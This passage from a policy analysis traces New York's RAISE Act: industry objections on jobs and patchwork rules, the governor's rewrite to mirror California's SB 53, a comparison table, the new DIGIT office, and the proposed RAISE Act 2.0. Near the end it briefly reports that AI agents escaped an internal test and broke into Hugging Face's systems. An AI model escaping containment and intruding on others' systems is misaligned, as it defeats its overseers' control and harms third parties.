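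The prediction that developers would leave is doubtful, because the bill would still have covered a company that moved its staff to New Jersey but kept its New York customers. The associations themselves complained that the bill would make New York a "de facto national regulator" for AI developers.

Nobody can yet measure the law's effect on jobs, because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. There is little sign that companies have left early because they expected it to hurt them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) describes Amazon, Google and OpenAI opening new offices in the city and counts more than 2,000 AI startups. Some of those offices may predate the law, and opponents used the same round startup figure in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the number has grown. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because in July 2026 Hochul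 halted construction of large data centers for a year, which could reduce AI investment regardless of the RAISE Act. By then, the law was also much milder than the bill the letters attacked.

### The sponsors' answer on innovation

Gounardes and Bores denied that New York had to choose between safety and growth. In their May 2025 op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, they wrote that the bill "imposes no burden on any academic or startup" and would help small companies compete by holding the biggest ones to rules.

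Bores argued more fully that fall, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, that competition punishes careful developers. If one company tests a model for six months and its rival tests for three, the rival launches first and wins customers, so the first company cuts its own testing the next time. He argued that a legal minimum would remove some of that pressure. On whether companies would leave, he wrote that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware" over New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial firms or the SHIELD Act of 2019, which requires any business holding New Yorkers' data to protect it.

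The SHIELD Act is a better comparison than Wall Street because, like the RAISE Act, it applies to companies based elsewhere. Banks are long established in New York, while most leading AI laboratories have their headquarters in California and could close a New York office more easily. Data security rules also didn't stop banks from selling their products, whereas the June bill could have kept a model off the market. Bores gave no figures on jobs or investment either.

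### The patchwork argument

Opponents use "patchwork" to mean differing state rules that one company must follow. Each state can choose its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and a developer that sells nationally has to satisfy them all. Because the developer usually offers the same model everywhere, the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the country.

When the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, no other state had a law on frontier models, so a patchwork of state rules was still a prediction. It became a practical problem on September 29, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI developers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but does not ban the release of dangerous models. In the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), Gounardes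 and Bores called SB 53 "pro-safety and pro-innovation" and said the two states could together create "a new, de facto national standard." That would require the two laws to be similar, but the June text of the RAISE Act differed from SB 53 in whom it covered and what it prohibited.

The sponsors' main reply was that states had to act because Congress had not. On the day the associations sent their letter, Gounardes and Bores attacked a Republican plan to bar state AI rules for ten years, calling it a "10-year regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025). In their op-ed, they cited the AI company Anthropic, which wanted governments to regulate by April 2026 and doubted that Congress would move fast enough.

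Bores agreed that Congress should set the standards, so the two sides differed mainly about what to do until it did. The sponsors preferred differing state rules to no state rules, and opponents disagreed. Congress did not settle the question in 2025, when two attempts to block state AI laws failed there, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

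### The signing and the rewrite

In December 2025 Hochul sent back the bill with its text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with California's SB 53. AI companies and startups had been urging her to follow California. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that she did not publicly explain the change, and think she expected less resistance from the industry. When she signed the act on December 19, she used the argument against a patchwork to support a state law, praising the act as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states," according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*.

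A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge them in court, and states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to do this, and think an act of Congress is the most likely way to displace the RAISE Act. They also note that a leaked draft of the order cited California's SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Copying California's law may therefore have made New York a less likely target.

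The agreed rewrite came as a chapter amendment, a later bill that changes a law on terms settled with the governor before signing. Bores introduced the Assembly version on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The version printed by the New York State Assembly (2026) repeals the June article and replaces it. It also moves the starting date to January 1, 2027, from the June text's 90 days after the law was signed.

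Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the amended act with SB 53 point by point. The table also includes the June text.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | A model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as amended act |
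| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Reports go to | Attorney general and Homeland Security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | No |
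| New whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes |

Coverage under the amended act no longer depends on what a model cost. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer." If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer." The laboratory with six $83 million models, exempt under the June text, would now have duties if any of them passed the computation threshold. But the amendment also removed the clause on distilled models, so a cheap near-copy of a frontier model can fall outside the law.

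Under the new definitions, a startup that fine-tunes an open model would also not ordinarily count as a frontier developer, because a company qualifies only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, and ordinary fine-tuning needs far less. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but the penalty section lets the attorney general seek fines only from large frontier developers.

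The amendment dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the requirement for "appropriate safeguards." A large frontier developer must instead publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and then follow it. This removes most of the uncertainty about what counts as an unreasonable risk, because the attorney general can hold a company to its own written commitments. It also gives the company a reason to promise little. Unlike the June text, the amended act has no express provision for asking a court to stop a violation.

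Developers still have 72 hours to report a safety incident, but fewer events count as one. The June text covered the theft of a model's weights if it gave evidence of increased risk of critical harm, while the amended act covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. China stealing a company's code, which Bores gave on a podcast as an example of a reportable event, would no longer qualify by itself. The amendment added a 24-hour deadline for telling the appropriate authorities, such as the police, about an imminent danger to life. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

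The maximum penalties are a tenth of what they were. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the cap is 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for a repeat.

The amended act creates a new regulatory office, although Bores and Gounardes had listed the absence of one among the bill's merits in their May 2025 op-ed. Large frontier developers must file a statement naming their major owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. If the office spent $10 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations, including new reporting requirements. It can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if that standard is at least about as strict.

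### Did the rewrite end the patchwork?

As soon as Hochul signed the law, business groups disagreed about whether it would add to a patchwork of state rules. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." The American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, thanked Hochul for her amendments but still saw "a growing patchwork of state-by-state AI regulations for small developers to navigate." Its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* called for a federal framework instead.

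Lawyers and analysts disagree in the same way. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the two laws' "overwhelming convergence" matters more than their differences, and note that legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced bills that overlap with SB 53. Pozza and colleagues, writing for business clients, call New York's law "another unique state standard."

The remaining differences between the New York and California laws add work but do not conflict. A developer can publish one framework for both states, and if it reports an incident to both within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York adds faster reporting, registration and a fee, which are small matters for a company with $500 million in revenue. The American Innovators Network's concern for small developers is harder to understand, because few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. It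 would make more sense as a worry about what other states might do, or about what New York's new office might later require.

By October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was using the RAISE Act as an argument against further regulation. The New York City Council was considering ten AI bills, one of which would require third-party validation before companies could sell or deploy AI systems. In testimony for the Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026) wrote that because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act, the city should assess whether it needed the bills. He also cited a Chamber report that most New York small businesses were concerned about a state patchwork of AI and privacy laws, though this doesn't measure what the rules cost them. Sixteen months earlier, the Chamber had wanted a moratorium on enforcing such laws.

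The White House has not accepted the alignment as a solution. In September 2026 one of its officials told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### The law in late 2026

The employee in that headline is Marc Gilman, former head of compliance at an AI security company. On September 21, Hochul named him deputy director of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT opened registration on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and said she was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE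 Act* (2026).

DIGIT is not known to have proposed any rules yet. Its regulations could determine how far New York departs from California, since DIGIT can require more reports without a new vote of the legislature. Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system.

Gounardes has already proposed going much further. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second bill that he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October. The RAISE Act 2.0 would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including those with no public product. They would have to report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and state-licensed examiners would check their safety practices. DIGIT could limit the computing power they used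 for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

The bill would bring back a form of outside review and let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. A first violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, the June text's maximum for a repeat violation.

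Encode, which supports the new bill, told StateScoop that events had strengthened the case for it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information.

The opponents' economic arguments would apply better to this bill than they did to the original act. California's SB 53 has no limits on computing and no licensed examiners, so New York would again have a substantially different law. If DIGIT's limits covered only computing done within New York, a developer could avoid them by training its models in another state. The original act gave developers no such reason to move work. In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislature's two-year term ends in December, so unless the bill passes by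 then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.
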